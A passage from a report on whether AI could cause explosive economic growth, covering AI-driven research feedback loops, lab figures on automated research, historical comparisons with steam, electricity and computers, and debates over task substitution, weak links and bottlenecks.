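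When Tadepalli ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges, 49% of runs led to self-sustaining acceleration. This never happened in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so 49% is probably too high as a forecast for software alone. It also leaves out growth in computing power, which would make acceleration more likely.

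Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI has helped research so far, while Tadepalli asks where recent trends would eventually lead. The loop could therefore be too weak today and still become strong enough later. Both calculations put the return to research close to 1, the dividing line in the simple model, and depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress.

The economic loop could also make up part of the shortfall. At 9% a point, the software loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. In the version of the model with economic loops, the economic loop would supply the remaining 40% if each extra index point led companies to increase their training compute by about 6%. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the size of that increase.

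### What the laboratories report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

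OpenAI announced the same month in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The company uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

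Both companies reported these results about themselves, and neither result measures how much faster research has become. Reading Anthropic's 26% as the share of research tasks that machines can do without people overstates that share. Even so, in Tadepalli's model, a 26% share could raise research effort to at most about 2.2 times its level without AI, given unlimited computing power.

Other company figures have similar limits. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but merging more code doesn't necessarily mean making more progress. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests the company finds AI coding valuable, though the starting share may have been tiny.

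Anthropic also compared its researchers' decisions with those of its models. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This result matters more for the loop than the amount of code does, because choosing what to try next is one of the tasks that could keep people in charge of research.

To measure the loop, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest experiments to measure how much a more capable model adds to research. The companies could share much of this without revealing how their models work.

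### Narrow progress and broad progress

AI that rapidly improves itself would not necessarily speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad capabilities, which raise output elsewhere. Only the narrow ones are part of the software loop. AI could therefore quickly get better at making algorithms efficient while its ability to run a hospital or a building site improved slowly.

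They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near future than a broad one, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result. A computer can test whether a program runs faster, and it can verify many mathematical proofs. But it takes years to find out whether a new way of organising a hospital works, and data on such tasks are scarce. We might therefore see breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in most other work.

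Their condition for a broad acceleration is stricter than for a narrow one. Suppose each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises new progress by 1.2%. Since this is more than 1%, the narrow loop speeds up. But if each 1% gain also reduces the benefit of further gains to broad capabilities by 0.3%, the net figure is 0.9%. This is below 1%, so broad capabilities do not accelerate.

Even the narrow loop could stall if AI improves only some parts of AI development. If training a model requires two processes that cost the same, making one of them free only halves the total cost. Some processes are also close to their limits. A program that already uses a computer chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Growth would then speed up only temporarily, unless AI starts to improve the other parts as well.

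Progress in one narrow area could also help in others. An AI system working on its own efficiency might discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, as people do, which would be useful in almost every kind of work. Aghion and colleagues add that an explosion in machine intelligence would transform the economy, even if physical work is essential, provided the machines could also greatly speed up innovation in physical tasks.

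The benefit would differ from field to field. Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on research in a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Software research can run almost entirely on computers, whereas research on a cancer drug requires trials in patients.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would hasten the acceleration that comes from automating production, but might not produce it alone.

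## Why did electricity and computers not change the trend, and is AI different?

Steam engines, electric motors, synthetic chemicals and computers transformed daily life, yet none of them is easy to see on a graph of economic growth. Output per person in the United States has risen almost thirtyfold since 1820, but at a fairly even pace of about 1.7% a year. In *The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023), a debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy uses this history to object to forecasts of explosive growth, since AI might also transform daily life without changing the trend.

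Economists call inventions like electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. They have uses in most sectors, keep improving and prompt further inventions. One well-known list includes waterwheels, lasers and the factory system. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, suspect that history is too short to have included so many separate technological revolutions.

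### Steam

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. This method counts two effects of a machine. First, workers have more of the machines to use, which adds the machines' share of national income multiplied by the growth in their number per worker. Second, the machines get cheaper to run, which frees resources for other uses.

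Between 1850 and 1870, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year. Income from steam engines was about 1.2% of national income, so the extra engines added 0.012 × 5.2, or about 0.06 percentage points, to annual growth. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points. Railways, which also ran on steam, added 0.26 points, bringing steam's total contribution to 0.38 points.

The table compares Crafts's results with estimates for American information technology by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, which he reports.

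| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to annual growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Information technology, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam had its largest effect about 80 years after James Watt patented his engine in 1769. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, and water power remained cheaper for many uses. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital. Textile mills could not run high-pressure engines economically until better boilers appeared in the 1840s. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

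Even at its peak, steam accounted for only about a third of the growth in British output per worker. The estimate leaves out indirect benefits, such as large factories clustering in cities. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850 but may have been more important afterwards. He also warns that growth accounting cannot measure how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because people would have invested in something else.

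### Electricity

The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s. According to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

Factory layout caused much of the delay. A steam engine drove all the machines in a building through long overhead shafts and belts. At first, many owners used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey buildings, and change one department without stopping the whole plant. But this usually required a new factory, and replacing an old one that still worked was rarely profitable.

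David and Wright found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the surge did not come from a few isolated inventions. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

They credit changes in the labor market and high investment as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Firms responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. High investment in the 1920s also helped pay for new factories.

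This surge was much weaker outside manufacturing. Productivity rose by 76% over the decade in manufacturing but by only 14% in farming and 22% in the private economy as a whole, or about 2% a year. Even a dramatic improvement in one large sector can therefore have only a modest effect on national productivity growth.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*.

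Computers were still a small part of the economy. Sichel estimated that hardware and software together earned about 1.6% of national income between 1987 and 1993. Both were growing by 15% to 17% a year, but because their share was so small, they added only about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth.

*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) compared digital technology with electricity. A new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, laws and ways of organising work, which usually take decades to develop. Productivity can suffer in the meantime, because firms pursue ideas that fail and old equipment loses its value. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) also found a long lag between invention and faster productivity growth for steam, electricity and information technology.

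In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts is less surprised by the delay, because computers had already added more to annual growth in the 1970s and 1980s than steam ever did. The comparison somewhat favors computers, since American statisticians adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality, but removing that advantage would lower the early figure by only about 0.2 percentage points. Crafts concludes that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers so soon.

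Oliner and Sichel's figures also show how a technology can be important without changing the trend much. Without the contribution of information technology, labour productivity would have grown by about 0.7% a year in all three periods. Information technology supplied half of the growth between 1974 and 1990 and nearly three quarters between 1996 and 2001. Even between 1996 and 2001, productivity grew by 2.4% a year, which was slower than in the 1950s and 1960s.

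### When land stopped holding growth back

Growth accounting can miss a technology's effect on which input is scarce. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that this effect was large in England after 1760.

They infer productivity from wages and population. In a simple version of their model, the real wage is:

W = (1 − q) × A × (Z / L)^q

W is the wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and q measures how much output depends on land. When the population grows, each worker has less land and wages fall. The Black Death and later plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had improved in between, the same number of people would have earned more in 1630.

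During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together. In the full model, which also includes capital, productivity growth is zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. All these rates are very low by modern standards.

Bouscasse and colleagues also use data on land rents and capital to estimate that q fell from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. Before coal, much of England's energy came from firewood, working animals and human muscle, all of which required land. Holding q constant raises their estimate of productivity growth between 1800 and 1870 from 5% to 16% a decade. The difference is about one percentage point a year, far more than Crafts credits to steam at any time.

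Steam probably did not cause all of that extra point. Coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales by 1700, long before Watt's engine, according to figures that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce. Anything else that reduced the need for English land, such as imported food, could also have lowered q. Still, the result suggests that removing a bottleneck can matter much more than growth accounting implies. If AI made human labour less of a bottleneck, as coal did with land, Crafts's small figures for steam could be a poor guide to AI's effect.

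### Two explanations of the steady trend

One explanation is that the gains from each technology fade as its uses run out, and new ideas become harder to find, so an economy needs steam, then electricity, then computers just to keep growing at about 2% a year. The American figures for 1974 to 2001 fit this explanation, since growth from everything except computers was slow. On this explanation, AI would be the next technology to keep the trend going, and growth would slow without it.

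Another explanation is that all these technologies left people as the scarce input. AI that could replace people would remove this limit, as in the machine-labour model. The table compares the technologies on this and other points, using figures for farming from Hanson's model of growth modes.

| Technology | What it multiplied | Time to spread | Measured effect on growth | Did higher output expand the workforce? |
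|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The sharing of ideas | Unknown | None available | Yes, through births |
| Farming | Food from each area of land | About 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of its full effect | Doubling time fell from about 224,000 years to 909 | Yes, through births |
| Steam | Mechanical power | About 60 years to match water power in Britain | At most 0.38 points a year | Through births, until about 1880 |
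| Electricity | Power wherever a machine needed it | About 40 years to reach half of US factory power | Factory productivity growth rose from under 1% to over 5% a year, partly for other reasons | No |
| Computers | Calculation and the handling of information | Several decades | 0.68 to 1.79 points a year | No |
| AI | Mental work, possibly including planning and research | Not yet known | Not yet known | Only if machines can do essentially all human work |

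We cannot tell from past growth which explanation is right, because no earlier technology could do all the work that people do. The two are also compatible, since AI could keep growth steady for decades while it does only some jobs, and raise growth later if it learns to do the rest.

If people are the scarce input, slower population growth should have slowed the growth of American output per person, but so far it has not. A likely reason is that more people took up research, a shift that cannot continue forever.

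### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

Clancy and Besiroglu discussed AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do, including running companies and designing experiments. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, lasting for at least a decade. Ten years at that rate would equal about 90 years of ordinary growth. Besiroglu put the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

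Besiroglu argued that acceleration has precedents. Growth sped up after the adoption of farming and again after industrialization, and several East Asian economies have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer countries. Clancy accepted these examples but pointed out that economists do not usually attribute any of them to a sudden increase in intelligence.

He then used a simplified version of Aghion and colleagues' model of automated research to explain how automation could continue for a century without raising growth. Inventing new technology requires many tasks, all of them necessary. If machines take over half of them, the people who did that work can move to the other half. Each remaining task has twice as many workers and takes half as long, so progress is twice as fast, however fast the machines are.

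If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, but inventing gets harder so that each task needs 1% more work every year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this resembles the twentieth century, when machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the people who did calculations by hand. In his model, growth can become explosive only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task. If inventing gets harder with each advance rather than with each year, machines would have to take over about 10% of the remaining tasks every year to raise long-run growth to about 20%.

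Besiroglu replied that Clancy's example makes bottlenecks too strict, because extra work on automated tasks is still worth something even if people remain slow at others. He thought output could rise by a factor of ten to a hundred or more even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated. If this happened over a few decades, growth would probably be explosive for a while.

We can check this claim with the task model from earlier in the report. The next table assumes that machines take over three quarters of all tasks and become so plentiful that only the remaining tasks limit output. An elasticity of zero corresponds to Clancy's example, in which tasks cannot substitute for one another at all.

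| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Total rise in output | Annual growth if it takes 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4-fold | 7% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 16-fold | 15% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.7 | 100-fold | 26% | 9.7% | 4.7% |

Besiroglu's range of increases is possible, but growth reaches 20% a year only if tasks substitute for one another fairly easily and the change takes about 20 years. If it takes a century, growth looks much more like it did in the past.

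Besiroglu said AI could automate work faster than earlier machines did. Engineers used to automate one small part of production at a time, and firms then had to make expensive changes around each new machine, whereas an AI system with all of a person's abilities could take over many tasks at once. Developers can also improve AI by adding computing power, which grows with investment, instead of relying only on human ingenuity. He said the computing power used to train AI systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade and had grown about 100-million-fold. (Doubling every six months for ten years gives only about a millionfold increase.) Clancy answered that this growth in computing power had not yet made the economy grow faster.

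Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation. Crops take time to grow, new drugs need trials, many professions require licences, and people pay to see human musicians perform. He does not think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but together they probably would. The products of fully automated industries might also become so cheap that those industries make up little of the economy.

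Besiroglu replied that with enough resources, engineers could test a hundred rockets at once instead of one a year. He added that companies would have strong reasons to automate whatever held them back. Clancy said companies have always had such reasons, and that rising wages and research spending had not raised growth in the past. He considered many of Besiroglu's answers speculative, and doubted that economic models can make reliable numerical forecasts so far outside past experience.

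Besiroglu concluded that any probability between 25% and 75% would be reasonable given the evidence. Clancy's main argument is strongest if AI takes over tasks gradually, as earlier machines did, and weaker if AI can do everything, because his own model predicts accelerating growth in that case. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether AI will reach full automation, and how quickly.

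### Where the comparison with AI fails

In Crafts's growth accounting, a technology's effect on growth depends on its share of national income. Steam engines never accounted for more than about 2% of British income, and information technology accounted for 6.3% of American business income even in the late 1990s. Human labour accounts for about two thirds of income. If machine workers came to account for 60% of income and their number per person grew by 20% a year, they would contribute 12 percentage points to annual growth by this method.

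Computing power grew enormously between the 1970s and the late 1990s, but information technology's share of income rose only from 3.3% to 6.3%. When people and machines do different parts of a job, cheaper machines tend to make the human part more valuable. Machines' share of income could approach labour's only if they could also do the human part.

The delays might be different too. Electricity required new factories, whereas an AI system that could do everything an office worker does could use the same software and deal with the same colleagues, so the firm would have little to reorganise. If AI could do only part of the job, the firm would have to work out who does the rest and who checks the results, much as factory owners had to work out where to put their machines. The history of electricity is therefore a better guide to partial automation than to full automation. Automating physical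 work would also require robots, and perhaps new buildings.

Earlier machines also depended on people to find new uses for them. People had to redesign factories to use electricity well, which delayed the gains from it. AI that was better than people at planning could help with this kind of reorganisation, but construction would still take time and people would still have to agree to the changes.

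### Who gained from earlier breaks

Growth sped up after people adopted farming and again after they industrialized, but most people did not quickly become better off either time. Archaeologists have often found that early farmers were shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them and had more signs of disease and poor nutrition. Farming produced much more food, but the population grew with it.

In England, real wages stagnated through the eighteenth century and into the early nineteenth, although the Industrial Revolution was under way. Historians call this Engels' Pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845. A common explanation is that the owners of capital took most of the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues instead attribute the pause to rapid population growth, which increased the number of workers competing for jobs and land. In their model, doubling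 the population lowered wages by about 38% before 1760, but by only 27% in 1860, because land mattered less by then.

One set of estimates suggests that between 1760 and 1860 the importance of labour in production rose from 0.23 to 0.36 and that of capital from 0.23 to 0.35, while that of land fell by almost half. If each input earned what it added to output, workers and owners of capital received larger shares of income and landowners a smaller one. Wages did not rise at first because the number of workers grew so much.

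Wages could later stay high partly because the human population responds slowly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population took one to four centuries to recover half its losses. If machines could do the same work as people, companies could respond to high wages by building more machines within a few years, so a labour shortage would keep wages high for much less time.

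## What could prevent faster growth, or end it?

Very fast progress in some industries can leave the growth of the whole economy almost unchanged. As the economist William Baumol explained in 1967, when an industry's productivity rises quickly, its products become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. They spend a larger share on things that improve slowly, such as nursing or teaching, so the economy's growth rate moves towards that of the slow industries. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, because the products of the slow industries keep getting more expensive relative to everything else.

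### How spending moves to what improves slowly

Suppose people initially spend half of their income on factory goods and half on care, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Factory output grows by 20% a year and care by 1%, so at first the economy grows by 10.5% a year. After about 13 years, people have ten times as many factory goods for each hour of care as at the start. A factory good then costs a hundredth as much relative to an hour of care, so factory goods have fallen from half of all spending to about 9%. The economy now grows by only 2.7% a year, although factory output is still growing by 20%.

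Aghion and colleagues combine this effect with automation in their task model. Machines' share of income rises as they take over more tasks, but falls as the products of those tasks get cheaper. In one example, machines begin with no tasks and take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year. They eventually do almost everything, but only about a third of income goes to them. The rest goes to people for the few tasks left. Growth stays steady throughout because it depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

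The example shows that growth can stay ordinary even when automation is nearly complete, but this result depends on the pace of automation. Aghion and colleagues say that economists do not know enough to predict whether automation will proceed faster or slower than prices fall.

### If machines make most tasks free

In a simple calculation with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, automating only some tasks raises output up to a limit. If machines make half of all tasks free and the people who used to do them stay idle, output doubles. If machines make 90% of tasks free, output rises tenfold. Spread over ten years, the tenfold rise is growth of about 26% a year, which then stops.

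The earlier calculations with this model assumed that displaced people move to the remaining tasks, which is why they gave gains of fourfold and a hundredfold instead. If machines do a share b of the tasks and σ is the elasticity, the two limits are:

People stay idle: (1 / (1 − b))^(σ / (1 − σ))

People move to the remaining tasks: (1 / (1 − b))^(1 / (1 − σ))

| Elasticity between tasks | Half of tasks free, people idle | Half free, people move | 90% free, people idle | 90% free, people move |
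|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times | 215 times | about 2,150 times |

A modest difference in the elasticity can therefore determine whether partial automation leads to a boom or to explosive growth. How easily workers can retrain matters almost as much. A radiologist might learn to rewire a house, but probably not quickly, so the realistic figure is between the two limits.

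### Weak links in the American economy

Kremer developed a theory in which one faulty part can ruin a whole product. It was partly inspired by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring had become brittle in the cold (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Charles Jones calls such parts weak links, and they could keep AI from speeding up growth. People now have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as the best computers offered in the early 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive.

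Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much weak links hold growth back. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They then combined the estimates with official data on output, labour and capital to work out how quickly machines and people had improved at their tasks.

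In every industry studied, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If machines had kept only the tasks they already did in 1950, total factor productivity in American business would have grown at least 87% less since then.

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

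They also chose a low elasticity between tasks, 0.3. At that value, making all software free would raise American output by less than 1%, because software makes up only about 2% of the economy. They assume that mental work earns half of all wages, or a third of national income. If AI did all of this work at no cost and the displaced workers stayed idle, output would rise by about 19%. If these workers instead doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, the gain would be about 48%, or only 4% a year over ten years.

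To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which machines gradually take over production and research. The simulation has a slow version, in which machines improve as fast as they have in private business, and a fast version, in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines beyond that of people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
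| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Outcome if machines eventually do every task | Explosive growth, but no visible difference for 75 years | Infinite output before 2060 |

In the slow version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its present rate. Growth speeds up because automation produces ideas, which produce more automation, but the tasks people still do limit the speedup for decades.

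If people always keep a few essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and growth in the slow version very gradually approaches 19% a year. That figure depends heavily on the feedback strength, which is 0.95 on a scale where 1 means explosive growth. At 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9%.

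Jones and Tonetti regard their two versions as extremes and think the future will probably fall between them. The fast version already fits the data badly, since it begins in 2020 with growth at about twice the historical average for American income per person. The numbers have also changed between drafts, and the March 2026 draft includes a warning that they may change again. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier draft in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. Markus' Academy, a series of economics webinars, summarised the result as possible explosive growth after a 75-year delay.

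Much of the disagreement about this model concerns robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. Its author thinks Jones's model would produce much faster growth with this assumption, and that the arrival of general-purpose robots explains nearly all of the disagreement. This is plausible, because growth in the model explodes once machines take over the last weak links.

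In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. But he argues that machines must first take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the first decade

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a working paper from May 2024, he concluded that AI would raise annual growth in total factor productivity by less than 0.1 percentage points over the following decade. At that rate, productivity after ten years would be at most about 1% higher than without AI.

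Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices the next month and estimated about 0.7 points a year, or roughly 7% over the decade. The sevenfold difference came from different readings of the evidence available in 2024. Acemoglu's paper also appeared nine months before Anthropic released its first coding agent, so it is now better read as a record of what AI seemed able to do then.

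Even the higher estimate would leave world growth below 5% a year. But both estimates cover only the first ten years, so they are not evidence against explosive growth after full automation.

### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine reasons why growth might not become explosive even if AI could do most or all of the work that people do. They judge how likely each one is to prevent explosive growth.

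| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Inputs that investment cannot increase quickly | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | 10–33% |
| AI that does not reliably do what people want | 10–33% |
| Statistics that fail to record the growth | 10–33% |
| Research that is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| Customers who prefer human work | 1–10% |
| The failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth | 1–10% |
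| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

If the nine objections were independent, these ranges would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none of them prevents explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the overall chance of explosive growth this century higher, at 33% to 66% if such AI arrives. They argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if large numbers of very capable machines can find a way around one bottleneck, they can probably find a way around others. They consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

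**Regulation.** Governments could limit the training of large AI systems, restrict the data companies may use, or require human supervision of AI in courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the potential gains would give countries strong reasons to relax or evade such rules. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, rather than to nuclear power. They also point to Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and Parliament gave up the bans in the 1840s.

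Limits on training would also become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu estimated that the cost falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and a government would need extraordinary surveillance to find everyone who could afford to train one.

This reply works less well against rules on how people use AI. A government can require a doctor's signature on every prescription without knowing who owns which computer. Several of the bottlenecks Clancy lists are rules of this kind. Lawmakers could change them, but he expects democracies to do so slowly. Competition between countries might speed up these changes. If one country grew by 30% a year and an equally large neighbour by 3%, the first would have about ten times the output of the second after a decade.

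**Slow experiments.** If half of a ten-year research project is spent waiting for results, even instant thinking would shorten it only to five years. Besiroglu thinks AI could reduce the waiting by running many tests at once, designing more informative experiments, learning more from earlier results, and replacing some tests of cars or computer chips with simulations.

If laboratories ran a thousand five-year drug trials at once instead of ten, they would still wait five years but get a hundred times as many results. Waiting slows research more when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because extra laboratories cannot help.

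**Scarce inputs.** Machines need land, energy and materials as well as other machines. Erdil and Besiroglu use history to make a rough estimate of the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the age of farming, and one new bottleneck has appeared in that time, the slow growth of the human population. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth becomes ten times faster again. They settle on a lower figure after looking at particular inputs, which is reasonable because the 40% estimate relies on a single past event.

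Land looks like a tighter limit than energy. Buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If each unit of output always needed the same area, growth of 30% a year would cover all of it in 16 years. Taller buildings and more productive factories would delay this. For any other resource, Besiroglu asks critics to show that the economy cannot do without it, that even advanced technology could not replace it, and that nobody could increase its supply tenfold. Clancy names rare earth metals as a possible bottleneck, but neither of them knew whether these metals meet all three conditions.

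It also takes time to turn savings into working factories. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and has reached about 15% in a single year, so explosive growth would require building twice as fast as China at its best. Erdil and Besiroglu model the delay by letting actual investment catch up gradually with what people want to invest, and conclude that it lowers growth only a little. But the size of the effect depends on the length of the delay. In their equations, an economy that would otherwise grow by 30% a year grows by about 22% if investment closes half of the gap each year, and by about 14% if closing half of the gap takes five years.

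**Slow automation.** Full automation might raise output 10,000-fold, but if that took 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Slow progress in robotics is the most likely cause of such a delay. Erdil and Besiroglu think the gap between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation could plausibly last about 30 to 40 years at most.

They add that steady automation leads to very uneven growth, because the last tasks are the most valuable to automate. Suppose machines take over 1% of today's tasks every year, with an elasticity of 0.5, enough machines for every task they can do, and displaced people moving to the remaining tasks. Output grows by 2% in the first year, and annual growth reaches 4% after 50 years, 11% after 80 and 23% after 90. Slow automation would then postpone explosive growth rather than prevent it. However, this assumes that the last tasks are no harder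 to automate than the first. If they are harder, automation slows down, and growth could stay steady, as Aghion and colleagues describe.

**Unreliable AI.** If companies cannot trust AI to do what they want, they may keep people in charge of important decisions. Today's language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, so people have to check their work wherever facts matter. For growth, this has the same effect as leaving some tasks unautomated. If people kept a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were one third, both of which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic assumptions, output could rise eightfold. If that rise took ten years, growth would average 23% a year, which is very fast but not explosive.

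**Preference for people.** Computers play better chess than any person, but people still pay to watch human champions. Customers might also insist on human teachers or therapists. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this applies to between 5% and 10% of today's tasks. With an elasticity of about 0.7, output could still rise between 3,200-fold and 36,000-fold before the shortage of people stopped it. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, output could rise only 27-fold if 10% of tasks required people.

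Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti explain that this is a different quantity. When machines get cheaper, firms also use them for more tasks, which makes capital and labour appear easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. The estimates are therefore compatible with a low elasticity between tasks.

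Official figures already miss some free digital services, but Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study which found that counting free content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. They expect statistical agencies to notice anything as large as explosive growth. In response to the concern that slow research could limit growth, they point to their model of cheap machine workers, which does not need better technology.

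### The case for a temporary boom

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, responds to Erdil and Besiroglu. One of its criticisms is that their models work only on a "knife edge". If doubling all machines, including machine workers, even slightly less than doubles output, diminishing returns set in and growth eventually fades.

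If technology stands still, diminishing returns to machines make growth fade, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the stock of machines is growing by 30% a year, and each doubling of it raises output by 93% instead of 100%. Ignoring wear, the stock would still be growing by about 20% a year after increasing a thousandfold.

Better technology can also make up for the loss. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that each doubling of research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. At that rate, growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling the machines raises output by more than about 60%. The Foundation for American Innovation essay predicts that the return to research will fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, partly because the amount of research needed to keep American growth constant has doubled every 13 years. But Bloom and colleagues'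 estimate already accounts for that trend. The return could still fall further, and so far there is little evidence either way.

A second criticism is that demand is limited, because people buy what machines make and have only 24 hours a day to enjoy it. The essay gives the example of the comedian Jay Leno, who owns more cars than he can drive. It also points out that Washington's coffee shops pay baristas about $17 an hour to pour coffee, although machines can already do it. Richer customers choose to pay for a person, so spending moves towards human work even where it isn't needed.

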